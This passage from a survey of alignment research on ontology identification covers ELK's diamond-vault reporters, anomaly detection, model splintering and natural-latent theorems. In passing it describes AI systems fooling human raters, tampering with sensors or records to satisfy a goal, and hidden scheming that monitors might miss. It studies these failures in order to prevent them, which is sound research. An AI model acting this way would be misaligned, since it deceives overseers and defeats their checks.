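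A translation between the models might help, but Demski raises two objections. There may be no good translation, in which case he wants the AI to fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. The people it is helping also have no particular reason to want the closest match. They want an AI whose estimate of depression is accurate by their own standards. They could come to trust its estimate more than their own, as a patient might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. Demski therefore proposes that an AI maximize people's values using models that, according to their beliefs, track the things they care about. The AI's estimate has to correlate with the true value of the variable, as people understand it. If it only had to match people's own estimates, the AI could succeed by fooling them.

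Wentworth replied to the original comment that a general method probably exists, provided it can report an error when a concept has no counterpart. He expected such errors to be fairly rare if natural abstractions work as he thinks they do. He agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors, and that the best solution would include the kind of philosophical work Demski wanted. He praised the follow-up post and said that researchers would ultimately have to use Demski's approach "at some level".

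Their positions are therefore largely compatible. A matching method could propose a counterpart for depression, and people's standards could determine whether to accept it. The ghosts example shows why matching isn't enough, since the AI couldn't work out from an error message what to do for Maria. But Demski's proposal has its own version of the pointers problem. "Endorse" and "track" are also concepts in people's models, and the AI would have to find out what they refer to before it could apply people's standards to anything else.

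### Kosoy's comparison with de Blanc

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Wentworth's post and considered its question important but "not that novel". She called it very similar to the ontological crisis in de Blanc's 2011 paper, except that Wentworth used causal networks instead of de Blanc's models, which move between hidden states, and described a translation from a person to an AI rather than one agent changing its own ontology. Kosoy thought causal networks might be the better approach, but that the post did little to show it.

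She is right that both ask how to carry a utility function from one model to another. Wentworth's version is harder in one respect because it involves two agents. De Blanc's agent has both models in full, but in Wentworth's version neither the AI nor its designers can read the person's model directly. They can observe the person's behaviour, and perhaps the brain that produces it. Wentworth also allows for a variable with no counterpart in the other model, whereas de Blanc's method would find one even for ghosts. But de Blanc proposed a method and tested it on an example, while Wentworth's post only states the problem.

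Kosoy's main criticism was that Wentworth had given the person a fixed world-model. People learn, so she thought it was better to treat their model as a *prior*, a set of hypotheses that each have a probability. This suggests how someone's values can survive the discovery that their current model is wrong, because the values could apply to every hypothesis in the prior. Researchers would still have to explain how one utility function can apply to many different hypotheses, and Kosoy sketched a formal model for this.

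Demski had considered a similar answer in his follow-up. He imagined people who justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If their beliefs already determine how they would react to learning that there are no ghosts, an AI could in principle infer the reaction and act on it. They might keep the rules and drop the explanation, give up everything the ghosts had justified, or try to work out what they would have valued if they had never believed in ghosts. But they might not trust their first reaction, and might want to think for a long time before anyone, including an AI, treated that reaction as what they really valued.

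## 2020 to 2026: three other continuations

Three other lines of research took up the old problem in these years. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looked for a way to train a translator between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Stuart Armstrong studied what should happen to a goal when the features that define it stop occurring together. Vanessa Kosoy made the problem part of a general theory of how agents learn and decide.

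### A diamond in a vault

In 2015 Christiano thought "ontology identification" was a strange name for the problem, but by 2021 he was using it himself. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its *predictor* takes the current camera image and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera would record. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video looks best to them.

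Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. If a sequence swaps the diamond for a fake, the video still shows a diamond and gets a high rating. But the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the swap would happen, since it predicted the resulting video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting that information out of the predictor.

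The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train it on cases they understand and hope it will also answer correctly in cases they don't.

To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with networks of variables. The person's network has one variable for where the diamond is. The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A reporter called the *direct translator* calculates the person's variable from the predictor's, by checking which points contain the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. They answer the question about the diamond as follows:

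| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief replaces it with a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can confidently label only the first two kinds of case. The reporters agree on those, so the training data doesn't favour either. If people mistakenly label a fake as real, the human simulator fits the data better, as in Demski's example of mislabelled bridges.

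The direct translator plays the same role as de Blanc's φ, which mapped states of a new model back to states of an old one. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what its functions should be, or why anyone should expect them to exist. They use "ontology identification" for the part of ELK in which the AI's model corresponds in some way to the person's and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. In other cases, the predictor might contain processes that themselves learn or pursue goals. They don't know whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

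*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits MIRI's researchers with having worked on the problem much earlier. It asks for less than they did in one respect, since it requires correct answers only to clear questions. A reporter should detect that someone has quickly swapped a diamond for a fake, but it need not decide whether a diamond is still the same one after someone has replaced its atoms one by one over many years. The paper asks for more in another respect, since it requires a method that works in the worst case and rejects any proposal that fails for even one plausible predictor. De Blanc's criterion fails this test because of cases like the screen that shows the right end of the corridor.

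### Attempts to favour the translator

Better training data might separate the two reporters. For example, someone could secretly plan a theft and then label a video of it that would fool anyone else. But a reporter could learn to simulate a person who thinks of every known trick, and it would still miss tricks that depend on physics nobody understands.

AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network by gradient descent may find useful knowledge more efficiently than any explanation people can follow. As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model predicts the videos best. That model might have no variable for the diamond. The people who were supposed to train the translator would then face an ontological crisis themselves and could no longer label anything except the video.

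Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing complexity, which should favour the translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. If the human model takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and the translator needs 2,000 definitions of 100 bits each, the translator takes only 200,000 bits and the penalty favours it. But if the predictor's model is so large and unfamiliar that each definition takes 1,000 bits, the translator takes 2,000,000 bits and the penalty favours the simulator.

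Another penalty discourages reading late stages of the predictor's computation. It should favour the translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished video. The counterexample is a thief who first disables the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is still undecided, so the simulator can answer before the translator.

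The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas. *ELK prize results* describes one proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a translator answers differently about a real diamond and a fake that look the same. But a reporter could also earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

These counterexamples are imagined, so while they show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, they don't show how often training would produce a human simulator. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

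Even a perfect reporter would not supply a utility function. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person could use the reporter to compare possible versions of themselves a day from now, asking whether each had really been fed and kept safe. The person would then choose which version should make the next decision. That version would choose a successor in the same way, and after many steps the successors might understand enough to judge the distant future. The AI would never have to translate a complete set of human values, but small errors could accumulate with each choice. The plan also assumes that a reporter can be reliable about clear cases without having to settle the unclear ones.

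### What an automatic translator would imply

Alex Flint and a co-author questioned that assumption in a reply to ARC. They define *automated ontology identification* as an algorithm that takes a predictor and a set of cases labelled by people, and produces a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed to be *conservative*, meaning it never answers yes when the truth is no, and *helpful*, meaning it correctly answers yes in at least one case that people could not have labelled.

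Because every yes is reliable, such an algorithm could add the new cases to its labelled training data and run again with a new predictor. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases, the true answer is yes in 400, and people can recognize 100 of those. Each round adds at least one of the other 300, so after at most 300 rounds the reporters together have found every true yes. With infinitely many cases, the additions could keep shrinking and never add up to the full set, and Flint and his co-author don't rule this out.

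They found the result suspicious because some of those cases would be very strange, and people extend their concepts to strange cases partly according to their values, which purely factual labels don't reveal. They have no formal proof that such an algorithm is impossible.

One reader replied that the question need not have an answer in every case. A reporter could say "ambiguous" whenever someone had taken the diamond apart and put it back together, and the AI could choose a plan in which the diamond was clearly safe. Another reader objected to the argument's assumption that a suitable predictor exists at every round, whatever cases people have already labelled. There was never much reason to believe this if the question has no clear meaning in some of the remaining cases.

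Flint and his co-author answered that knowing when to stop also requires values. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because its mirror-image molecules can't use the molecules in ordinary food. A reporter should not simply say the dog is healthy. If the robot does the same to a diamond, the owner has lost nothing. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless too, so a reporter can't tell from geometry alone whether a change is dangerous.

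The replies show that a reliable reporter need not end up answering everything, since it can refuse any case that looks too different from its training data. But as the dog example shows, a reporter this cautious has to refuse many harmless plans to be sure of refusing the harmful ones, unless it has a model of what people want from dogs and diamonds.

### From translation to explanation

By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a different approach that doesn't require translating "diamond". Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with videos in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and actually does. Researchers try to explain, in terms of the predictor's computation, why it predicts a diamond in these cases. Given a new plan, they ask whether the same explanation still applies.

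In a predictor that simulates physics, the normal explanation for the picture might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, that explanation fails because the arrangement has changed, even though the picture looks the same. It fails even if the fake is a perfect copy, because atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, and the thief has removed them all and put others in their positions.

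The post also proposes a test in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. One sensor is at (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). A *glider*, a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, takes 200 steps to travel from one to the other. In the training data, whenever the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first, a single glider set off both. The method should detect a new case in which two separate gliders happen to set off the sensors 200 steps apart.

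This approach resembles Taylor's suggestion of looking at how a state came about as well as what it looks like now. It avoids searching for a variable that means "diamond", but it relies on a definition of "explanation" that ARC did not yet have. It also flags every new mechanism, including harmless ones. If the owner moved the diamond to a better vault and displayed a hologram in the old one, the method would raise an alarm even though nothing was wrong.

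The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then made finding and using explanations its main subject. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, from 2024, ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report. One experiment from that period tested methods for estimating the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. A method inspired by ARC's theory did better than running the model on random inputs, but not better than searching directly for inputs that trigger the rare output.

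*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visitor's earlier impression that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. By 2025, ARC had organized its work around the *matching sampling principle*, the conjecture that, for networks of any design with random weights, one can estimate the average output from the weights at least as well as by running the network on samples. For one simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that does better than sampling by tracking statistics of the signals from layer to layer.

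The aim is to estimate the probability of catastrophic failures that tests would miss. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in ten billion, a million random tests have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such an input. An estimate based on the model's weights would not require finding one.

The question that drove ELK remains on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) agenda, but it is no longer central. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, Mike Winer lists anomaly detection as optional. He writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it has mostly been set aside for now. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align an AI to, which would require a function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world. To score states of the world, ARC would again have to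 find what people care about in a description that may not mention it.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan depends on two bets. One is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely. In a footnote, the director still hopes that explanations will help define training goals in terms of the causes of what people observe, as ELK was meant to do, but adds that ARC has not spent much time on this recently.

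What an automatic search would explain is also disputed. In a discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, part of a critical series by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, one participant pointed out that ordinary training concentrates on whatever improves a model's performance. A search for explanations would also have to cover secret scheming, which may not affect performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect it. The participant could not see what would guide the search to do this. The same difficulty would arise if a hidden swap of the diamond left no trace in the training videos.

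### When the features of a goal come apart

Christiano and colleagues described Armstrong's subject as the other half of ontology identification and deliberately set it aside. Armstrong starts with a partial translation that works in ordinary cases and asks how to extend a goal to cases where its meaning is no longer clear. In 2020 he called this problem *model splintering*. An approach that seems safe in one imperfect model becomes dangerously underdefined in a more general one. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending the concept or goal correctly.

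*Technical model refinement formalism*, his first attempt at a mathematical version, defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. He meant it to describe how to move from one imperfect model to another without assuming that anyone has a perfect model to compare them with. He soon replaced most of it with a longer treatment.

The heating agent can illustrate the idea. Suppose that in every situation its programmers have seen, three features go together: the air is at 20 degrees, the thermometer reads 20, and the person in the room is comfortable. A goal based on any of the three fits their examples. The agent then learns more physics and finds new options:

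| Option | Air at 20 degrees | Thermometer reads 20 | Person is comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the whole room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put the thermometer in warm water | No | Yes | No |
| Aim an infrared lamp at the person | No | No | Yes |

The single concept of a warm room has splintered into three. Wireheading is the same kind of failure, since the reward no longer matches what it was meant to measure. Armstrong also applies the idea of splintering to limits on an AI's power. One proposal measures an agent's power by how well it could achieve various goals, and penalizes changes in that measure. In typical situations this restricts both power and side effects, but in more general ones the measure can stop corresponding to them.

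De Blanc's U∘φ can't represent the problem, because it gives the same utility to all detailed states that correspond to one old state, even when people would care about the differences between them. Armstrong treats those differences as a reason to reconsider the goal. When the possible extensions of a goal disagree, an agent could ask people, as the learners that Taylor and colleagues had discussed would, or choose the option whose worst score under any extension is highest. In the table, that option is heating the whole room.

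This works well because one option satisfies all three goals. If the heater broke, the agent would have only the thermometer bath and the lamp, and each scores zero under at least one goal. Caution would then give it no reason to prefer the lamp, although any person in the room would prefer it. The agent also has to think of the right extensions. For example, someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not ask whether a healthy dog could digest its food.

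Armstrong's approach can't replace ELK, because an agent can't notice that two features have separated until it can find both in its model. The approach does address the decisions about carbon-14 and chimpanzees. The concern on Arbital was that a formula would make these decisions without anyone noticing. Armstrong's formalism, however, mostly describes such decisions rather than making them.

### A fixed ontology with room for new physics

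Kosoy wanted values to survive a change of model without having to be translated afterward. She sketched an approach in her review of Wentworth's post on the pointers problem. The approach uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory she developed for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true state of the world.

A Bayesian hypothesis gives every outcome a definite probability, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives, and it chooses the action for which this value is highest. If the heater will warm the room with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and a gas fire will do so with a probability of 0.6, the agent compares 0.4 with 0.6 and lights the fire. An agent that used the midpoint of the range, 0.65, would choose the heater.

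This caution guarantees the infra-Bayesian agent at least the expected utility it calculated for the worst case, as long as the true distribution lies somewhere in its set. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained to Filan that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even-numbered bits of a sequence and leave the odd-numbered ones open. A Bayesian agent has to assume something about the odd bits, and if it is wrong, it may fail to learn the pattern in the even ones.

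Kosoy's model of values begins with a deliberately vague *ontological model*. This has a set of states, a reward *r* for each state, and loose rules for how one state can follow another. Every hypothesis about the world has to be a refinement of it, with its own, more detailed states and a map ι from those states to the original ones. The detailed states must change in ways that the loose rules allow. The reward of a detailed state *s* is then:

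$$r'(s)=r(\iota(s))$$

This has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ. De Blanc's agent adopts a new model and then searches for φ, whereas Kosoy's agent considers only hypotheses that come with a map. Its reward is therefore always defined, however often its beliefs about physics change.

De Blanc's corridor shows what this achieves. If a step to the right in the ontological model always leads to the next of four cells, a corridor of five cells is not a refinement, and the agent can never believe in it. Under looser rules, where a step from an inner cell may also leave the agent where it is, five cells fit in at least two ways, because the new middle cell can count as part of the old second cell or the old third. In the first case, a step from the new second cell to the middle one leaves the agent in the old second cell, which the looser rules allow.

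If the goal is to stand in the second cell, the middle cell is worth 1 under one map and 0 under the other. An agent that gave the two hypotheses equal probability would value it at 0.5, almost exactly as de Blanc's program did. Here 0.5 is a real expected utility, because the agent is uncertain which map is right. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the agent will stay uncertain forever unless its prior favours one of them. Kosoy noted that she had not worked out what an agent could be guaranteed to learn in such cases.

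The fixed ontology also has to be right about what matters. Maria believes in ghosts, so every hypothesis in her model would assign them a mood, even the hypothesis that the noises come from the pipes. Her reward would always be defined, but an agent using her model could never conclude that there are no ghosts to please.

Kosoy wants an AI to help a person using both the person's utility function and prior, so that relying on the AI is rational from the person's point of view. To let the AI do better than the person, she would give it other sensors and actions, including access to a programmable computer. By running programs, the AI can in effect consider more hypotheses than the person can.

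### Goals about computations

Kosoy and Alexander Appel went further with *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which they presented as a formal theory of naturalized induction. Its hypotheses describe the universe from the outside rather than what the agent will observe. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the universe where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. If its code runs nowhere in a universe, the agent can more or less ignore that universe.

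To illustrate the advantage, Kosoy gave Filan the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera. An agent like AIXI could take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. "All pixels are black" is a short description in terms of the agent's inputs, so the hypothesis is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. From the outside, the camera is just another object, so a law of physics that mentioned it would be absurdly complicated.

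The utility function depends on which computations the universe runs. If a person's happiness is a certain kind of computation, it can run in a brain made of classical atoms or one made of quantum fields, and the utility function applies equally to both. Like AIXI's possible inputs, the possible computations stay the same when the agent's theory of physics changes. But a computation can take place far from the agent's sensors, so a goal about computations does not reduce to a goal about inputs.

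This requires a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program. Soares had noted in 2014 that nobody had one, and Kosoy and Appel's theory is an attempt to supply it. It also connects goals with decision theory. If the agent's code runs in several places, the agent has to consider the effects of that code's output in all of them. Predictors that simulate the agent raise a similar issue, and Kosoy says that infra-Bayesian agents deal with them roughly as functional decision theory recommends. Wentworth had hoped to settle what a good map is before turning to such questions, but in Kosoy's theory an agent can't test a map against its observations without an account of its own code.

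The theory suits some goals better than others. A universe that contains a diamond may run the same relevant computations as one that contains only a perfect simulation of it, and then a utility function of this kind can't prefer the real diamond. Someone who values happiness still has to specify which computations count as happiness, so part of the pointers problem remains. The theory also requires that running an additional computation never makes things worse, which Kosoy calls the *monotonicity principle*. An agent that obeys it can want more happy minds, but it can't simply want less suffering, because that would mean wanting certain computations not to run.

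## 2021 to 2026: natural latents as a guarantee of translation

Kosoy guaranteed a map back to the old ontology by considering only hypotheses that include one. Wentworth hoped that such maps would often exist without this restriction, because different minds studying the same world would learn many of the same concepts. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* of 2021 is that the information about a system that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system, that people's everyday concepts correspond to such summaries, and that many kinds of learners, including AI systems, will form roughly the same ones. If so, an AI that replaces its theory of physics will probably still have concepts corresponding to "tree" and "temperature".

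*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* uses a field of tulips and sunflowers as its example. People who know no botany can see that these are two kinds of plant, but someone from another culture could not work out from a few examples what counted as polite in Victorian society. In the guide's data, the sunflowers are yellow and mostly over 1.5 metres tall, and the tulips are red and under 1 metre. Anyone who knows a plant's species learns nothing more about its height from its colour, and either colour or height alone is enough to identify the species. A latent variable with both properties, as species has here, is a *natural latent*.

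The hypothesis is about the world and about learners, so only evidence can settle it. The mathematics of natural latents is narrower in scope and gives conditions under which one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another agent's model.

### The theorem

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as long records from instruments at opposite ends of a room. Each agent explains the observables with a latent variable Λ, and Alice does not know what kind of latent Bob uses.

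The theorem assumes *agreement on observables*, meaning that both models give every combination of values the same probability:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid M^A)=P(X_1,X_2\mid M^B)$$

It also assumes that both agents' latents satisfy *mediation*. The observables must be independent of each other for anyone who knows the latent:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The bias of a die mediates between rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll by seeing another. A mediating latent accounts for everything the observables have in common.

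The remaining condition, *redundancy*, is that each observable determines the latent by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. If every small patch of a photograph of a bicycle shows the bicycle's colour, the colour is redundant across those patches. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. According to the theorem, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

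The argument that a natural latent is enough starts with a fixed value of Bob's latent. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent because his latent mediates between them, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But redundancy makes f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) equal with probability 1, and this holds in Bob's model too because Alice and Bob agree about the observables. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's, so hers is a function of his.

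For the converse, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, since someone who already knows X₁ can't learn any more about it from X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of every latent Bob might use, it has to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so it has to be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper pointed out that the converse needs the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise her latent could be a constant, which is a function of every latent but carries no information about X₁ or X₂.

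The first half of the proof does not use that assumption. Any redundant latent, natural or not, is a function of every mediating latent. A natural latent therefore contains the least information of any mediating latent and the most of any redundant one, so two natural latents over the same observables are the same variable under different names. If Bob sorts the plants into "snarks" and "boojums", using slightly different limits on height and colour from Alice's, the plants he calls snarks will be the ones she calls tulips, up to a small error.

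De Blanc's program returned the best available map between two models, even if that map was poor. The theorem gives a condition under which an exact map must exist.

### A goal about one of three bits

A small case shows what this means for a goal. Let S, A and B be independent fair bits, and let X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B). The observables have only S in common. The table compares four possible latents:

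| Latent | Does it mediate? | Bits still unknown given X₁ | Bits still unknown given X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (S, A) | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A | No | 0 | 1 |
| A constant | No | 0 | 0 |

Only S is natural. The latent (S, A) explains the observables just as well, but X₂ contains no information about A.

Suppose Alice's utility is 1 when S is 1 and 0 otherwise. Bob's latent might be S, (S, A), (S, B) or something more elaborate, but as long as it mediates, he can calculate S from it, and therefore her utility. If Alice cares about A instead and Bob's latent is (S, B), A is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in every state of his latent. Each state has an average utility of 0.5, so the goal no longer distinguishes between them.

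The goal could still translate if Bob happened to use (S, A) too, but Alice has no guarantee that he will. Bob can also find A in the record X₁. However, a goal about the record is a goal about inputs, which gives an agent a reason to tamper with the record.

### Approximate natural latents

Real observables rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short. The mediation error, ε_med, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real distribution and one in which the latent mediates perfectly. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the entropy that remains in the latent for someone who knows only one of the observables. If Λ mediates between two observables and Λ′ is redundant, both approximately, then:

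$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{med}+2\,\epsilon_{red}$$

When both errors are 0, so is the entropy on the left, and Λ′ is exactly a function of Λ.

The worked example is a coin with an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which in effect records whether most of the flips were heads. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is 0. The first batch determines its own median, but the second predicts that median only with high probability. Adding up the cases by computer gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with a full bit for someone who knows neither the bias nor the flips.

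The error is small because the two batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. The guaranteed limit is also higher than the actual uncertainty, which is about 0.04 bits by direct calculation. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves the limit to 0.058 bits, because one of them is 0.

### The heating agent again

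Temperature is one of the paper's main examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, two chunks far enough apart are nearly independent, because the chaotic motion of the molecules wipes out other connections between them.

To apply this to the heating agent, the observables must be things both of its models can describe. Long records from instruments in two corners of the room qualify, but a list of the positions and speeds of classical atoms doesn't, because the quantum model has no such list. If the old and new models make the same predictions about these records, and the new one explains why the two records match, then the new model must contain something that determines the temperature. Soares had thought it plausible that an accurate quantum model would contain counterparts to familiar things. The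 theorem gives a condition for this that one can check, at least for things like temperature.

An ontological crisis usually begins when an agent finds a model that predicts better. The guarantee can still apply, because the old and new models need to agree only about the two observables in question. For example, classical and quantum physics make nearly the same predictions about thermometers in a living room, even though they disagree about the light from a hot object. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could check whether a concept is likely to outlast their current theory by looking for natural latents over parts of the world that the theory already predicts correctly.

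The condition fails for the corridor that turned out to have five cells, because the two models predict different numbers of moves between the two end signals. These sequences of moves and signals were the only evidence that gave "the second cell" a meaning, so the theorem does not determine what should happen to that goal.

### When predictions almost agree

Even for thermometers, the old and new models agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a June 2024 post on the research programme's own results, shows by counterexample that two models can make nearly the same predictions without having nearly the same natural latents.

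Let X₁ be a message of a million random bits sent through a communication channel, and let X₂ be the channel's output. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, so that X₂ equals X₁. Bob is almost certain that the output is random and independent of the message. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their models is then only about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a million. Alice's natural latent is the whole message. Bob's is a constant, because in his view the message and the output have nothing in common. Both latents have errors of around a billionth of a bit, yet Alice's contains a million bits of information about the observables and Bob's contains none.

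Some readers doubted that this was a defect. Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the channel, and a small amount of evidence sometimes should change how people divide up a subject. One reader compared the case to a short paper whose clever experiment decides between two theories of the brain. A single test of the channel would also bring Alice and Bob into agreement, since a matching output would shift Bob's odds by a factor of about 2 to the power of a million.

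This answers the objection for agents that already have plenty of data about the observables. It helps less in an ontological crisis, where the agent adopts a hypothesis that was very improbable under its old model. An agent that started with Bob's beliefs and received 50 bits of evidence for a working channel would be unsure which natural latent to use, and with a little more evidence it would replace its old one completely.

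The post suggests a partial repair, in which each agent constructs its latent by randomly redrawing each observable given the other. In the example, one agent's latent still contains about a million bits more than the other's, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the data. A later addition to the post includes a proof that a similar result holds in general, with a bound that weakens as the number of variables grows. Wentworth and Lorell also mention a version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction that tolerates approximate agreement.

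*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* offers a test for an agent that has several models and is unsure which is right. The agent takes a weighted average of their predictions and looks for a latent that is natural over the average. If the latent stays natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural over each model. For example, if "market conditions" passes the test for a set of models that predict share prices, every model in the set takes market conditions into account. If one of the models outputs random prices, the test will fail. An agent whose goal is defined in terms of a latent that passes could switch between these models without losing the goal. But it can't run the test on a model nobody has thought of yet, and new physics usually involves such a model.

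### Noise and rare exact cases

Exact natural latents almost never occur. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, from June 2026, connects this to results in information theory from the 1970s. Let X₁ be a fair bit, and let X₂ be a copy of it, except that with some probability a new random bit replaces the copy. The table compares two measures of what they share. *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of the other. The last column gives the entropy of the largest variable that Alice could calculate from X₁ alone, and Bob from X₂ alone, with no risk of disagreement:

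| Probability of replacement | Mutual information | Shared with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 0.955 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.714 bits | 0 bits |

If there is any noise, every combination of the two bits is possible. Alice's answer for 0 must then match Bob's answers for both 0 and 1, and so must her answer for 1. Alice and Bob can therefore guarantee agreement only by ignoring the data.

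The approximate theorem was meant for such cases. If the copy of S in the three-bit example had a 1% chance of being replaced, knowing X₂ would leave about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about S. Knowing a latent that mediated exactly would leave no more than that, so a goal about S could be translated almost as reliably as before.

Quantities that vary continuously are harder. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, from July 2026, uses a weaker form of redundancy, which asks only how much each observable would add to what the other reveals about the latent. Writing I for mutual information, it derives a rule that holds for any latent and any two observables:

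$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)=I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The left side is the sum of the redundancy errors, and the last term is the mediation error. If a latent mediates exactly, every bit it carries beyond what the observables share counts as redundancy error. A latent that carries less information can avoid this error but may leave some of the connection between the observables unexplained.

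For two observables with a joint normal distribution, the post calculates the best trade-off between mediation error and redundancy error. As their correlation approaches 1, a latent that mediates exactly has a redundancy error of about half a bit on each side. Allowing some mediation error can reduce the largest error to about 0.21 bits, but no lower. The bias of a die behaves similarly. If Alice and Bob each have a long run of rolls, adding Bob's run to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit more information about the bias whether she started with a thousand rolls or a million.

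This qualifies the claim that temperature and bias are natural latents, though not by much in practice. As the correlation between the observables approaches 1, the information they share grows without limit, while the error stays below half a bit. At a correlation of 0.9999, they share about 6.1 bits. The error is smaller for discrete categories than for continuous quantities. If Carol knew that her coin had a bias of either 0.4 or 0.6, a batch of 1,000 flips would leave, on average, less than a billionth of a bit of uncertainty about which. An AI would therefore probably find it easier to preserve a goal about species than a goal that depended on small differences in a measurement.

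The weaker form of redundancy lets a latent contain random noise, so it doesn't have to be a function of the data. The relationship between these *stochastic* natural latents and the *deterministic* ones in the 2025 theorem was not established until 2026. Wentworth and Lorell had published a proof in 2025 that stochastic natural latents imply deterministic ones, with errors at most nine times as large. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe how they spent about 20 hours working through that proof to reduce the factor of nine, but instead found a fatal flaw.

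Lorell returned to the problem using AI models and the proof checker Lean. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) proved that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Readers soon reduced the factor to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 0.1 bits. The original factor would have guaranteed only an error below 1.8 bits, which is useless for a concept that contains only one or two bits.

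### How to divide the world

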